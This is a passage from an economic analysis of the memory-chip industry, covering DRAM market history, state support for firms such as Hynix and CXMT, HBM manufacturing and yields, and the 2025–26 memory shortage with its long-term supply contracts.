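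The Japanese government's role is harder to judge. Irwin calls its support modest and points to a research programme that gave chipmakers $200 million over four years. Flamm thinks the government mattered more. The government had protected the home market until the mid-1970s, and its research programmes concentrated on mass-producing chips for computers, especially DRAM. The American government spent about ten times as much as Japan on semiconductor research in 1986, but mostly for defence. Public money and protection probably helped the Japanese firms become good at making DRAM, while their banks and parent companies paid for the factories they used to push the Americans out.

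The US government acted after Japanese firms had taken over the market from American ones. In June 1985 Micron filed a complaint accusing Japanese firms of dumping (selling abroad for less than a fair price), and the Commerce Department opened a second case on its own initiative. Facing heavy duties, Japan signed an agreement in 1986 to end dumping. The Commerce Department then set a minimum price for each Japanese firm every quarter. In a secret letter, the Japanese government also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 per cent of Japan's chip market within five years.

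Japan's industry ministry, MITI, had no legal power to make companies cut production. It published forecasts to guide their output and could delay export licences for firms that ignored the guidance, but firms found ways around the controls. They complied more fully after President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in April 1987. Irwin and Klenow estimate that the agreement had roughly the same effect as a 25 per cent rise in Japanese firms' costs for 64K and 256K chips. The price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, although a boom in computer sales also contributed.

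The US and Japanese governments had changed the output and price of DRAM, but they had little control over who gained. Japanese producers earned about $1.2 billion on 1-megabit chips in 1988 alone, according to market analysts. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry because it guaranteed high profits to memory makers, about 90 per cent of them Japanese, and raised costs for chip users outside Japan.

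No American firm that had left DRAM came back. Several American firms planned a joint venture called U.S. Memories, but it collapsed in January 1990 because it lacked money and computer makers such as Apple would not promise to buy its chips. The agreement on price floors did help the American firms that had stayed, including Micron, whose sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. It also helped the Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which were not subject to the floors and entered the market faster because prices were high.

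### South Korea and the rescue of Hynix

The Korean firms had help from abroad and from their government. Samsung licensed its first 64K design from Micron in 1983. From 1986, the government coordinated and partly paid for a joint project in which Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar developed a 4-megabit chip. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that state support was critical to the early growth of chip industries, including South Korea's, and that only the United States built one without substantial foreign technology.

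Samsung may not have depended on the state for long. It belonged to a large conglomerate, and its own electronics divisions bought some of its chips. When Micron accused the Korean firms of dumping in 1992, the US Commerce Department provisionally put Samsung's dumping margin, the gap between its prices and fair value, at 87 per cent, then cut it to 0.74 per cent after seeing the company's cost data. The South Korean government had offered an agreement like Japan's to end the case, but Micron opposed it and the US government did not pursue it.

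Hynix is much stronger evidence that state backing mattered. Hyundai and LG (formerly Goldstar) merged their memory businesses after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and the merged company, Hynix, could not pay its debts when DRAM prices collapsed in 2001. Its creditors, including banks owned by the Korean state, gave it more time to repay, lent it more money and exchanged debt for shares. Micron negotiated to buy Hynix's memory business in 2002, but Hynix's board rejected the deal.

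Competitors argued that the rescue was a subsidy. In 2003 the United States imposed countervailing duties (import taxes meant to offset a foreign subsidy) of about 44 per cent, and the European Union imposed duties of about 35 per cent. Japan followed with about 27 per cent in 2006. The main question was whether the South Korean government had directed private banks to take part, since a bank that lends for its own commercial reasons is not giving a state subsidy. South Korea challenged the American duty at the World Trade Organization and won before a panel in 2005. The Appellate Body overturned the panel's main findings that June, partly because the panel had judged pieces of evidence separately instead of together.

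The duties made Hynix's exports more expensive, but the company survived. SK Group, another Korean conglomerate, eventually bought it, and as SK Hynix it came to lead the HBM market. If its creditors had not rescued it, South Korea might have only one large memory maker, and perhaps Micron would own Hynix's factories.

### The last exits

Bail-outs did not always save DRAM makers. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in January 2009 after several bail-out packages. Elpida, which NEC and Hitachi formed in 1999 by combining their DRAM operations, was bailed out by the Japanese government in 2009 but went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought it the following year.

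The counts below do not all cover the same group of firms, but they show roughly when the narrowing happened.

| Period or chip generation | Group of producers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 4K chip, introduced in 1973 | American | 15 |
| 16K chip, introduced in 1976 | American | 12 |
| 64K chip, introduced in 1979 | American, at the peak | 10 |
| End of 1985 | American, selling to other firms | 2 |
| 1974–92, average per generation | Worldwide, selling to other firms | 18 |
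| 2008 | Largest worldwide: Samsung, Hynix, Micron, Elpida, Qimonda | 5 |
| From 2013 | Largest worldwide: Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | 3 |

Japanese and then Korean firms replaced the American firms that left the DRAM business early, so those exits did not leave the world short of producers. State support matters most in explaining why the new firms entered, and it also explains why Hynix survived its debts. Scale better explains what happened after 2008. Germany and Japan had both supported their companies but then stopped paying, and the companies were too small or too weak to finance another round of investment themselves.

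Governments may even have delayed the narrowing. The Potomac Institute says that the memory industry created essentially no economic value between 1996 and 2012, meaning that its profits only covered the cost of capital, and blames heavy investment by several Asian states. Subsidised factories kept supply high and prices low, which hurt every maker without state support. On this view, subsidies made the industry less profitable for years, so firms needed more private money to survive.

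As companies left the DRAM business, the number of owners fell more than the number of factories. Micron bought Texas Instruments' DRAM business in 1998 and later bought Elpida, and it acquired most of its Asian plants through purchases and joint ventures. Customers lost a supplier each time, even when the factory kept making chips.

### How CXMT entered

CXMT began in 2016 as a joint project between Zhu Yiming, the founder of the Chinese chip design company GigaDevice, and the city government of Hefei. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how CXMT got the technology, experienced engineers and money it lacked.

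Much of CXMT's technology came from Qimonda, a German firm. A subsidiary of a Canadian patent company bought about 7,000 of Qimonda's patents and applications in 2015 for roughly €30 million, and licensed a large set of DRAM patents to CXMT in 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said they obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. One of the designs CXMT acquired from Qimonda puts part of each memory cell's transistor in a trench in the silicon, which makes the cell smaller and reduces leakage. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron also use this arrangement.

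Documents rarely explain how to get a good yield, so CXMT hired people who already knew how. They included Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led early-stage DRAM development at Qimonda and its parent companies, and engineers from South Korea and Taiwan. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to the company. These transfers resemble the spillovers that Irwin and Klenow measured, except that some were allegedly illegal. They also fit Goldberg and colleagues' finding that new chip industries need foreign technology.

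Hefei's state investment funds provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan needed for CXMT's first phase. The national chip fund and the surrounding province, Anhui, also provided state money, according to TrendForce. CXMT first made an annual profit in 2025, after accumulating losses of about 36.65 billion yuan ($5 billion), and few private investors would have waited that long.

Goldberg and colleagues find that China's chip subsidies are not unusually large for the size of its market. That may be true, but their database of government policies leaves out Chinese financial support, much of which comes from local governments like Hefei's. They also infer subsidies from a model of production costs, but the foundry data they use for this end in 2019.

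The memory shortage then made CXMT profitable, which subsidies alone had not done. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT still spends over 30 per cent more than its rivals to make each bit of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM, but prices were so high in early 2026 that its operating margin reached about 70 per cent. In the first quarter, it shipped only 11 per cent more bits than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose by about 57 per cent. TrendForce reports a quarterly profit for shareholders of 24.8 billion yuan, about two-thirds of the losses CXMT had built up since its founding.

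CXMT sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange in July. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) gave the fundraising target as 29.5 billion yuan, but TrendForce put the possible proceeds at 66.6 billion. The company can now pay for more of its own expansion. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000 but far below SK Hynix's 595,000 and Samsung's 720,000.

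They also expect DRAM to stay scarce until perhaps 2028, so CXMT may not face a glut for some time. When one comes, CXMT's higher costs will put it in much the same position as firm B in the example above, except that CXMT's largest shareholders have already shown they will pay for years of losses.

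## Why high-bandwidth memory is harder to enter than ordinary DRAM

CXMT sells about a tenth of the world's DRAM but hardly any HBM, although an HBM stack consists mostly of DRAM dies. One reason is that CXMT started late. SK Hynix began developing HBM in 2013 and earned very little from it for years, and Samsung disbanded its HBM team in 2019 because it expected the market to stay small. Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, thinks CXMT passed over HBM because it also expected a small market.

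Samsung's experience suggests that HBM is also hard to make. Samsung was mass-producing the second generation, HBM2, in 2016, two years before SK Hynix. But at the end of 2024, Samsung was still struggling to meet Nvidia's standard for the newest HBM, even though it had its own foundry and decades of experience with DRAM.

### From wafer to accelerator

HBM makers first make the DRAM dies, using ASML's lithography tools as they would for ordinary memory. The layout is different, because power for the upper dies has to pass through the lower ones. If the voltage drops too far, the upper dies stop working properly. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, report that SK Hynix cut one such drop by up to 75 per cent in HBM3E, partly by using almost six times as many power connections. They think HBM makers have more trouble with yield in making the dies than in stacking them.

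The maker then etches narrow holes into the dies and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry power and data between the layers. SK Hynix's HBM4 has more than 20,000 of them, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Uneven etching or filling can leave a via that doesn't conduct, and stray copper can contaminate the circuits. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell tools for this step too. An ordinary DRAM line has no equipment for making vias, and Patel and colleagues call this the main bottleneck in converting a line to HBM.

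Manufacturers then thin the wafers. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes how researchers built a laboratory version of a stack. They attached each wafer to a temporary carrier, ground it down to 50 micrometres (a standard wafer is 775) and plated copper pads on the back. They then removed the memory wafer from its carrier, covered its solder bumps with a film and cut it into dies. Dies this thin warp and break easily. Disco, a Japanese company, is the leading maker of the grinders, while Camtek and Onto sell optical tools that check the bumps for defects.

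Samsung and Micron use heat and pressure to bond each die to the stack, with a film filling the gaps. SK Hynix melts the solder for the whole stack in one batch, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound it developed with the materials company Namics. The batch method is faster. TrendForce reports that it also conducts heat about twice as well, though ServeTheHome's live notes from SK Hynix's own talk report the reverse. With either method, solder can fail to stick, air pockets can form and bumps can miss their pads. The bumps are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine that places the dies must be accurate to within a few micrometres.

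Hanmi, a South Korean company, had a near monopoly on those machines. In autumn 2024 SK Hynix placed a large order with a rival, Hanwha, allegedly at a higher price, and in April 2025 Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that without them SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products within months, if not weeks. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and those from another supplier, ASMPT, did not work for 12-layer HBM3E. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers came back. Without any government's help, Hanmi had made the largest HBM producer place an order it apparently didn't want. Hanmi may not be able to do this again, because its competitors are improving their machines.

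The base die at the bottom of the stack has to work at full speed without overheating. SK Hynix tests each finished stack before shipping it, using the kind of memory tester that Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make. Stacks that pass go to TSMC or another company for packaging. The materials in the package expand by different amounts as they heat up, which strains the joints. According to SK Hynix, packagers used to add memory last but now add HBM first, so the stacks also have to survive the rest of the assembly.

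### How losses compound

A maker can test DRAM dies before stacking them and discard the bad ones, so at a wafer yield of 80 per cent it loses a fifth of its dies. Without that test, only 7 per cent of 12-die stacks would contain no bad die.

Losses during bonding are harder to contain because one bad bond can ruin a stack of good dies. If each bond independently succeeds with probability p, the share of good stacks after n bonds is pⁿ. The figures below are illustrative and are not any company's yields.

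| Success at each bond | 8 bonds | 12 bonds | 16 bonds | 20 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% | 44% | 36% |

For a 12-layer stack, a maker with a 99 per cent success rate per layer uses 13.5 dies for every 12 it sells, while one with a 95 per cent rate uses 22. The second maker needs 64 per cent more dies for the same output, even if each die costs the same to make.

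Success rates this high require very reliable joints. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating the cost of multi-die chips, calculates bonding yield by raising the success rate of one joint to the power of the number of joints. If each layer had 16,000 joints and all of them had to work, only about one joint in 1.6 million could fail for 99 per cent of layers to succeed.

The simple formula is probably too optimistic for tall stacks. Patel and colleagues point out that small defects add up, so a slight tilt may be harmless after a few layers but unacceptable after twelve.

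Companies rarely publish yields. *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%, sharpening AI memory race* (Chen, 2026) reports that the "reliability yield" of Samsung's next-generation memory passed 70 per cent in internal tests. If every loss came from 12 bonds, a 70 per cent yield would mean about 97 per cent success at each bond, while the 20 to 30 per cent yield that CXMT expects for HBM3E would mean roughly 89 per cent. A difference of about eight percentage points per bond would therefore be enough to separate a competitive product from a very expensive one.

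### Three times the silicon

HBM also needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, according to a May 2026 statement by Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations (Otto, 2026, *Micron*). The ratio rises with each generation.

Part of the difference comes from the space that the vias take up. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3 and 0.296 for one of its ordinary DDR4 chips, a ratio of 1.85. Getting from 1.85 to 3 takes another factor of 1.6, and lower yields probably explain much of it. (This is only a rough split, since the threefold figure is for newer products.)

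Suppose a DRAM maker processes 100,000 wafers a month and moves 30,000 of them to HBM. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, those 30,000 wafers produce as many bits as 10,000 did before, so the company's total bit output falls by 20 per cent. A newcomer with poor yields would lose more. While a shortage keeps ordinary DRAM very profitable, CXMT gives up a lot of easy income for every HBM stack it makes, so its reasons for making HBM may have more to do with Chinese policy than with profit.

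### Why the buyer has to approve each supplier

An accelerator with eight 12-layer stacks contains 96 DRAM dies. Raghu Sreeramaneni of Micron told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that memory accounts for about 90 per cent of the silicon in such a package. He added that one unreliable die is a problem for the whole package (quoted in Fireside Alpha (2026), *Hot Chips '26*). If one die in a thousand failed in use, about 9 per cent of accelerators would contain a failed die. The owner can't replace a faulty stack the way they could replace a memory module in a PC. Patel and colleagues say that HBM is already the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

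Nvidia and other processor designers test each maker's stacks before buying them in volume, a process called qualification. Approval for one product does not cover the next. SK Hynix was already mass-producing 12-layer HBM4 for Nvidia's Rubin platform in August 2026 when its 16-layer version entered qualification, according to Financial News' *Samsung aims to give HBM a 'brain,' while SK builds ultra-high stacks* (2026).

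A buyer can also demand more than the industry standard requires. JEDEC, the industry's standards body, set a speed of 8 gigabits per second for each HBM4 data connection, but Nvidia asked for more than 10, according to TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper *Hankyung*. Tom's Hardware's *HBM4 mass production delayed as Nvidia pushes memory specs higher* reports that all three makers had to redesign their products, which delayed mass production by at least a quarter.

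Qualification can take a few months or much longer. Samsung began sending samples of HBM4E, the generation after HBM4, in May 2026 and passed Nvidia's tests in late September, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026). Samsung had not confirmed this, and such reports can be premature. *Samsung could start making its most important AI memory chip ever* (Shaik, 2025) reported in December 2025 that Samsung's HBM4 had passed, but two months later TrendForce's *HBM4 Validation Expected in 2Q26* (2026) still listed all three makers as being in the final stages. Making HBM4 takes more than six months from wafer to final packaging, so to avoid being late, a maker has to start production before approval and risk making stacks that the buyer rejects.

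Samsung's trouble with HBM3E shows how much a delay can cost. It missed the chance to sell Nvidia large quantities, and TrendForce puts its share of HBM output in 2025 at 20 per cent, against 59 per cent for SK Hynix. By the second quarter of 2026, when HBM4 was on sale, Samsung had a third of HBM revenue. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) valued the whole HBM market at about $35 billion in 2025. A third of that market instead of a fifth would have brought Samsung roughly $4.5 billion more in sales that year. Nvidia's tests explain only part of the gap, because the United States also banned HBM sales to China, which had provided about 20 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in 2024.

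Nvidia is the largest buyer of HBM, so its approval largely determines who counts as a supplier of the newest generation. This gives it some control over who sells HBM and which technology they make, and no government takes part. But Nvidia has only three makers to choose from, and rejecting one makes it more dependent on the other two. Micron had also sold all of its 2026 HBM by December 2025, so Nvidia has good reason to help a struggling supplier win approval.

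Nvidia may even have to change its own designs. Patel and colleagues expected its later Rubin Ultra accelerator to have a terabyte of HBM4E per GPU. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia is reconsidering the accelerator's memory while Samsung and SK Hynix prepare to ship Nvidia eight-layer stacks of HBM4. Shorter stacks need fewer dies and bonds.

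Qualification is less of a barrier for CXMT inside China. Its customers there cannot legally buy new Korean stacks, so they have a reason to accept parts that Nvidia would reject.

### HBM4 and the move to foundry-made base dies

HBM4, the newest generation in production, has twice as many data connections per stack as the previous generation. A stack's bandwidth is the number of connections times the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes.

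| Generation | Connections | Speed of each | Bandwidth per stack | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 8 Gb/s | 1.0 TB/s | In production |
| HBM4, JEDEC standard | 2,048 | 8 Gb/s | 2.0 TB/s | 12 layers in production, 16 in qualification |
| HBM4, Nvidia's request | 2,048 | over 10 Gb/s | over 2.5 TB/s | In production for Rubin |
| HBM4E, Samsung's version | 2,048 | 14 Gb/s | 3.6 TB/s | In customer testing |

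All of this data passes through the base die. Memory makers used to build base dies with much the same process as their DRAM, but a foundry's logic process makes faster transistors that use less power. Wing VC's *The Memory Triopoly* argues that HBM4's wider connection requires the base die to be made with a logic process. Samsung can use its own foundry, while SK Hynix buys its base dies from TSMC. But Micron designs and makes its HBM4 base dies in-house and has shipped stacks for Rubin since March 2026, so a foundry is not yet essential.

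HBM may become more customised as base dies do more. Samsung has proposed moving the memory controller, which manages the flow of data, from the GPU to the base die. The controller takes up 5 to 10 per cent of the GPU's area, and Samsung says that using the freed space for computing could raise performance by 10 to 20 per cent. Micron plans customised versions of HBM4E and says customers will pay extra for them.

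Investors disagree about who would profit. BEP Research's *The Bandwidth Tax* predicts that foundries, packaging companies and designers of base dies will take a growing share of spending on bandwidth. Fireside Alpha reports Kim Jung-ho's opposing view that custom HBM will turn memory makers into suppliers of whole systems and free them from the usual cycle of shortage and glut.

The move to customised base dies probably affects each memory maker differently. It should strengthen Samsung, which can sell the memory, the base die and the packaging together. SK Hynix gains a better product but depends more on TSMC, which also packages most of the finished accelerators. Customisation weakens the buyer in one respect, because a processor built around one maker's base die cannot easily take another maker's stack. The maker also takes a risk, because it cannot sell the stacks to anyone else if the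 buyer cancels. A newcomer would need an advanced logic process as well as good DRAM, and export controls also restrict China's foundries.

### Hybrid bonding

An HBM stack has to be about as tall as the processor beside it. For HBM4, JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 micrometres to 775, the thickness of a standard wafer. With 20 memory dies and a base die, each layer would get less than 37 micrometres on average, including the gap above it.

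Hybrid bonding eliminates the solder bumps and the gap they create. A machine places one polished die directly on another at room temperature, and their insulating surfaces stick together. Heating the stack above 200°C then joins the copper pads. Without the gap, heat escapes more easily from the finished stack, and the dies can be thicker than in a bumped stack of the same height.

The surfaces must be almost perfectly clean, because silicon is stiff and a tiny particle can hold a large area apart. *CATCH* models the probability that a bond avoids this problem as 1/(1 + D × A), where D is the number of damaging particles per square centimetre and A is the bonded area. As an illustration, for a die of 1.4 square centimetres and 20 bonds, one particle per 100 square centimetres would leave 76 per cent of stacks undamaged, while one per 10 square centimetres would leave 7 per cent. Taller stacks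 are also more likely to separate at the edges, according to *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026). Bonding whole wafers together avoids handling thin dies one at a time, but it also joins good dies to bad ones, so it suits only wafers with high yields.

Memory makers have therefore postponed hybrid bonding several times. JEDEC allowed taller stacks, which made 16 layers possible with bumps, and SK Hynix now presents hybrid bonding as the route to 20 layers or more. Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack* reports that the company has verified a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack but did not disclose the yield.

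A switch from solder bumps to hybrid bonding could help a late entrant, because years of practice with solder bumps would become less valuable. But the established makers have more money for research and are already testing the method, so they may extend their lead. Toolmakers are more likely to gain. If machines from Besi, a leading Dutch maker of hybrid bonding equipment, replaced those of the South Korean firms Hanmi and Hanwha, the Dutch government would gain influence over a step that now depends largely on Korean equipment. AI Frontiers noted in February 2026 that the American controls of December 2024 did not cover hybrid bonding tools, which left Chinese companies free to buy them before the rest of the industry needed them for HBM.

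## What memory makers decide about supply, customers and price

Governments can limit which tools a memory maker buys, but the maker decides what to produce with the tools it already has. The memory shortage that began in 2025 has made those decisions very profitable. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80 per cent (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Samsung's chip division had a margin of 72 per cent, even though it includes a foundry as well as memory, based on figures in *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (Xinhua, 2026).

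### How ordinary DRAM became scarce

DRAM prices surged in late 2025 as demand from AI data centres outran supply, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market research firm IDC. The Korea Times reported in *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025) that by October, SK Hynix had "virtually sold out" of HBM, other DRAM and NAND for all of 2026.

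The makers had been moving wafers to HBM, which needs about three times as many per bit. Phones and laptops don't use HBM, so their makers lose the whole output of every wafer that moves. They also can't build anything without memory, so they cut their purchases only a little when the price rises. Suppose that a 1 per cent price rise reduces purchases by 0.3 per cent. (The number is invented.) If makers move a share m of their ordinary DRAM wafers to HBM, the price has to rise until buyers want only what is left:

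new price = (1 − m)^(−1/0.3) × old price

Moving 10 per cent of the wafers away from ordinary DRAM raises its price by 42 per cent, and the price more than triples if 30 per cent are moved. Data centres also wanted more of it for their servers, which would have raised the price even if no wafers had moved.

Ordinary DRAM can become expensive enough to be more profitable than HBM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that this would happen with DDR5 and HBM3E in 2026. That did little to help phone and PC makers, because servers use DDR5 too. Citing TrendForce's research, 蘇's *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) reports that the big makers were still moving advanced production to server memory in the fourth quarter of 2026. HBM brings in only about a tenth of DRAM revenue, so it probably explains how the shortage began better than why it has lasted.

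Makers and large buyers usually negotiate contract prices every quarter. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The forecast rise fell to 13 to 18 per cent for the third quarter, in TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and to 10 to 15 per cent for the fourth, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). For 2027, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives forecast rises of 5 to 10 per cent in the first quarter, slowing to 0 to 5 per cent in the last. Compounded, the 2027 forecasts would still leave prices 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end of the year than at the end of 2026.

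Almost all of the industry's revenue growth over the past year has come from higher prices. TechRadar reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year before, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent. The makers earned roughly 4.5 times as much for the same quantity, though part of that increase may come from selling a larger share of expensive products.

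### Who got memory and who went short

Memory makers put cloud companies first. A Samsung executive said in July 2026 that the company had signed long-term contracts with the "five major global data center clients", which may be Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft, according to *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit* (Kim, 2026). *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports IDC's December estimate that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity.

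IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027. Over the same two years, it expects the average phone price to rise by half, to $682, and shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to 180 million. It forecasts 227 million PCs in 2027, the fewest since 2005.

Large phone makers have suffered much less than small ones. In the first quarter of 2026, Samsung and Apple each shipped over 3 per cent more phones than a year earlier, while Xiaomi shipped 19 per cent fewer, according to Popal, Scarsella and colleagues (2026). In May, IDC (2026) predicted that large companies with leverage over suppliers would gain share, and that some small Android brands in emerging markets would close. Memory is a large part of the cost of a cheap phone, so the cheapest models were the first to decline. Shipments of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 per cent in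 the second quarter, IDC (2026) reported in August.

Making its own memory did not protect Samsung's phone business from the higher prices. Its mobile, television and appliance division lost money in the second quarter, partly because components cost more. The newsletter writer aaig says in *Samsung earnings call* that the division pays the same prices for memory as everyone else. If so, being part of Samsung may have given the phone business a secure supply of memory but not a lower price.

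Some buyers outside the data centre business also secured supply by committing early. General Motors signed a long-term agreement with Micron, according to Mobility Global (2026). Carmakers have a particular reason to commit early, because they take a long time to approve new components and can't easily switch suppliers in a shortage.

Memory makers can also stop making a product. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its brand for selling memory directly to consumers. 蘇 reports that the big makers are phasing out GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, just as some PC brands are reconsidering it to save money. The big makers are also cutting production of DRAM for televisions and routers, whose makers now depend heavily on smaller Taiwanese suppliers.

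Buyers without contracts may have the most difficulty getting memory chips in 2027. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over two to three quarters. Total output is very unlikely to fall that far while the makers are expanding, so the estimate makes more sense if it refers to the supply left after they have served their contract customers.

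### Contracts that run to 2030

In the past, a buyer could usually wait for a glut and then demand a lower price. Memory makers are now using the shortage to sell part of their output years in advance, on terms that would still apply in a glut.

Micron has published the most detail about its agreements with customers. It had signed 16 by June 2026, most of them running from 2026 to the end of 2030, according to its *MU 3Q26 transcript*. Fortune (2026) reports that the customers include four large cloud companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers. The contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they no longer want it. Each contract also has a price ceiling, roughly at the market price of the second quarter of 2026, and a price floor.

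With a ceiling of $10 and a floor of $4 (invented numbers), a customer pays $10 when the market price is $15 and $4 when it is $2. Between those limits, the customer pays close to the market price. The ceiling protects the customer if the shortage worsens, and the floor protects Micron if there is a glut.

S&P Global (2026) reports that the agreements guarantee Micron at least $100 billion in revenue, and that customers have put up about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. The agreements cover about a fifth of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND, according to tbreak. At Micron's average prices in the third quarter of 2026, a fifth of its DRAM would bring in about $160 billion over five years, before counting NAND. The price floors therefore seem to be well below two-thirds of current prices, so a fall in the market could still cost Micron a lot of money.

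| Maker | Share of output under long-term contracts | Usual length | Known customers | Security for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 60–70% of DRAM and NAND capacity, planned | 5 years, renegotiated annually | Five largest data centre clients | Not public |
| SK Hynix | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 5 years | 14, mostly or entirely cloud companies | Agreed price range, deposits |
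| Micron | About 20% of DRAM and 33% of NAND | 5 years, 3 for carmakers | 16 agreements, including General Motors | Price floor, $22 billion in deposits and credit |

The Samsung percentages come from aaig and are the weakest evidence in the table. SK Hynix's contract terms come from *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), an account of the company's October earnings call.

Nobody has tested these contracts in a glut. Micron's security equals 22 per cent of the guaranteed revenue. If a customer could leave by forfeiting only that security, it would gain from doing so once the market price fell more than 22 per cent below the floor price. Micron could sue for the rest, but might hesitate to sue a cloud company it hoped to supply for another decade.

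### What the largest buyers could bargain for

Price ceilings have already cost the makers money. SK Hynix's profit for the second quarter of 2026 was 60.5 trillion won, below the 64 trillion analysts had forecast. TrendForce's *SK hynix Posts Record 2Q Results but Misses Estimates* (2026) reports that analysts blamed the company's cautious price increases, particularly under long-term contracts. Customers also influence which products are made. 蘇 reports that makers agreed to produce more low-capacity server modules because customers wanted them, though still not enough.

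When large buyers' prices are capped, smaller buyers bear more of the increase. TrendForce expected that, from the third quarter of 2026, server memory prices would rise mainly for customers without long-term contracts and for extra chips that contract customers bought outside their agreements.

Even the cloud companies' bargaining power has not kept their costs down. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that the largest of them will increase capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027. For every $100 these companies spent in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on processors, buildings and everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, with $102 going on memory and $48 on everything else. The forecast may well be too high, but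 it implies that memory makers' revenue from their largest customers would grow by more than those customers' total capital spending.

Nvidia can keep a supplier's HBM out of its accelerators by refusing to qualify it, but it can't make the three suppliers produce more. When asked about Nvidia's reported switch to 8-layer stacks, SK Hynix said customers wanted more stacks from the same total capacity so they could build more accelerators. If so, a memory shortage is leading the largest buyer of HBM to change its own product. SK Hynix has an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that Nvidia wants less memory per chip.

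Buyers and sellers of HBM4 also have a lot of room to bargain over price. EconoTimes reports a TrendForce range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for 2027, at which a 36-gigabyte (288-gigabit) stack would cost about $860 to $1,580.

### When to build

All three companies lost money on memory in 2023 and cut their investment, which helps explain why few new factories were ready when demand surged. They are expanding now, but slowly compared with demand. SK Hynix plans to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026 and to start production at the first of its new factories in Yongin in 2027. Micron's two new plants in Idaho will open in 2027 at the earliest, according to CSIS. Samsung and SK Hynix have announced plans to invest another 800 trillion won ($554 billion) in a new hub in south-western Korea. Samsung also planned to begin building a factory in Texas in late 2026, but does not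 expect it to start production until 2030.

Lack of money isn't the main obstacle to expansion. SK Hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, more than its operating profit for the third quarter. It also promises a large increase in investment in 2027, so the payouts don't prove that it is limiting expansion. But investors give it a reason to be careful. Kim reports that both Korean companies' shares fell in July despite record profits, partly because shareholders worried about the cost of expansion.

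SK Hynix forecasts that the shortage will last through 2030. It says that DRAM and HBM capacity is effectively sold out to 2029 and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. Both claims should be discounted somewhat, because the first includes deals still under negotiation and buyers in a shortage often order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect a long shortage, because they become more willing to sign five-year contracts. IDC, a research firm that doesn't sell chips, expects relief in the second half of 2028.

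### What governments tried to change

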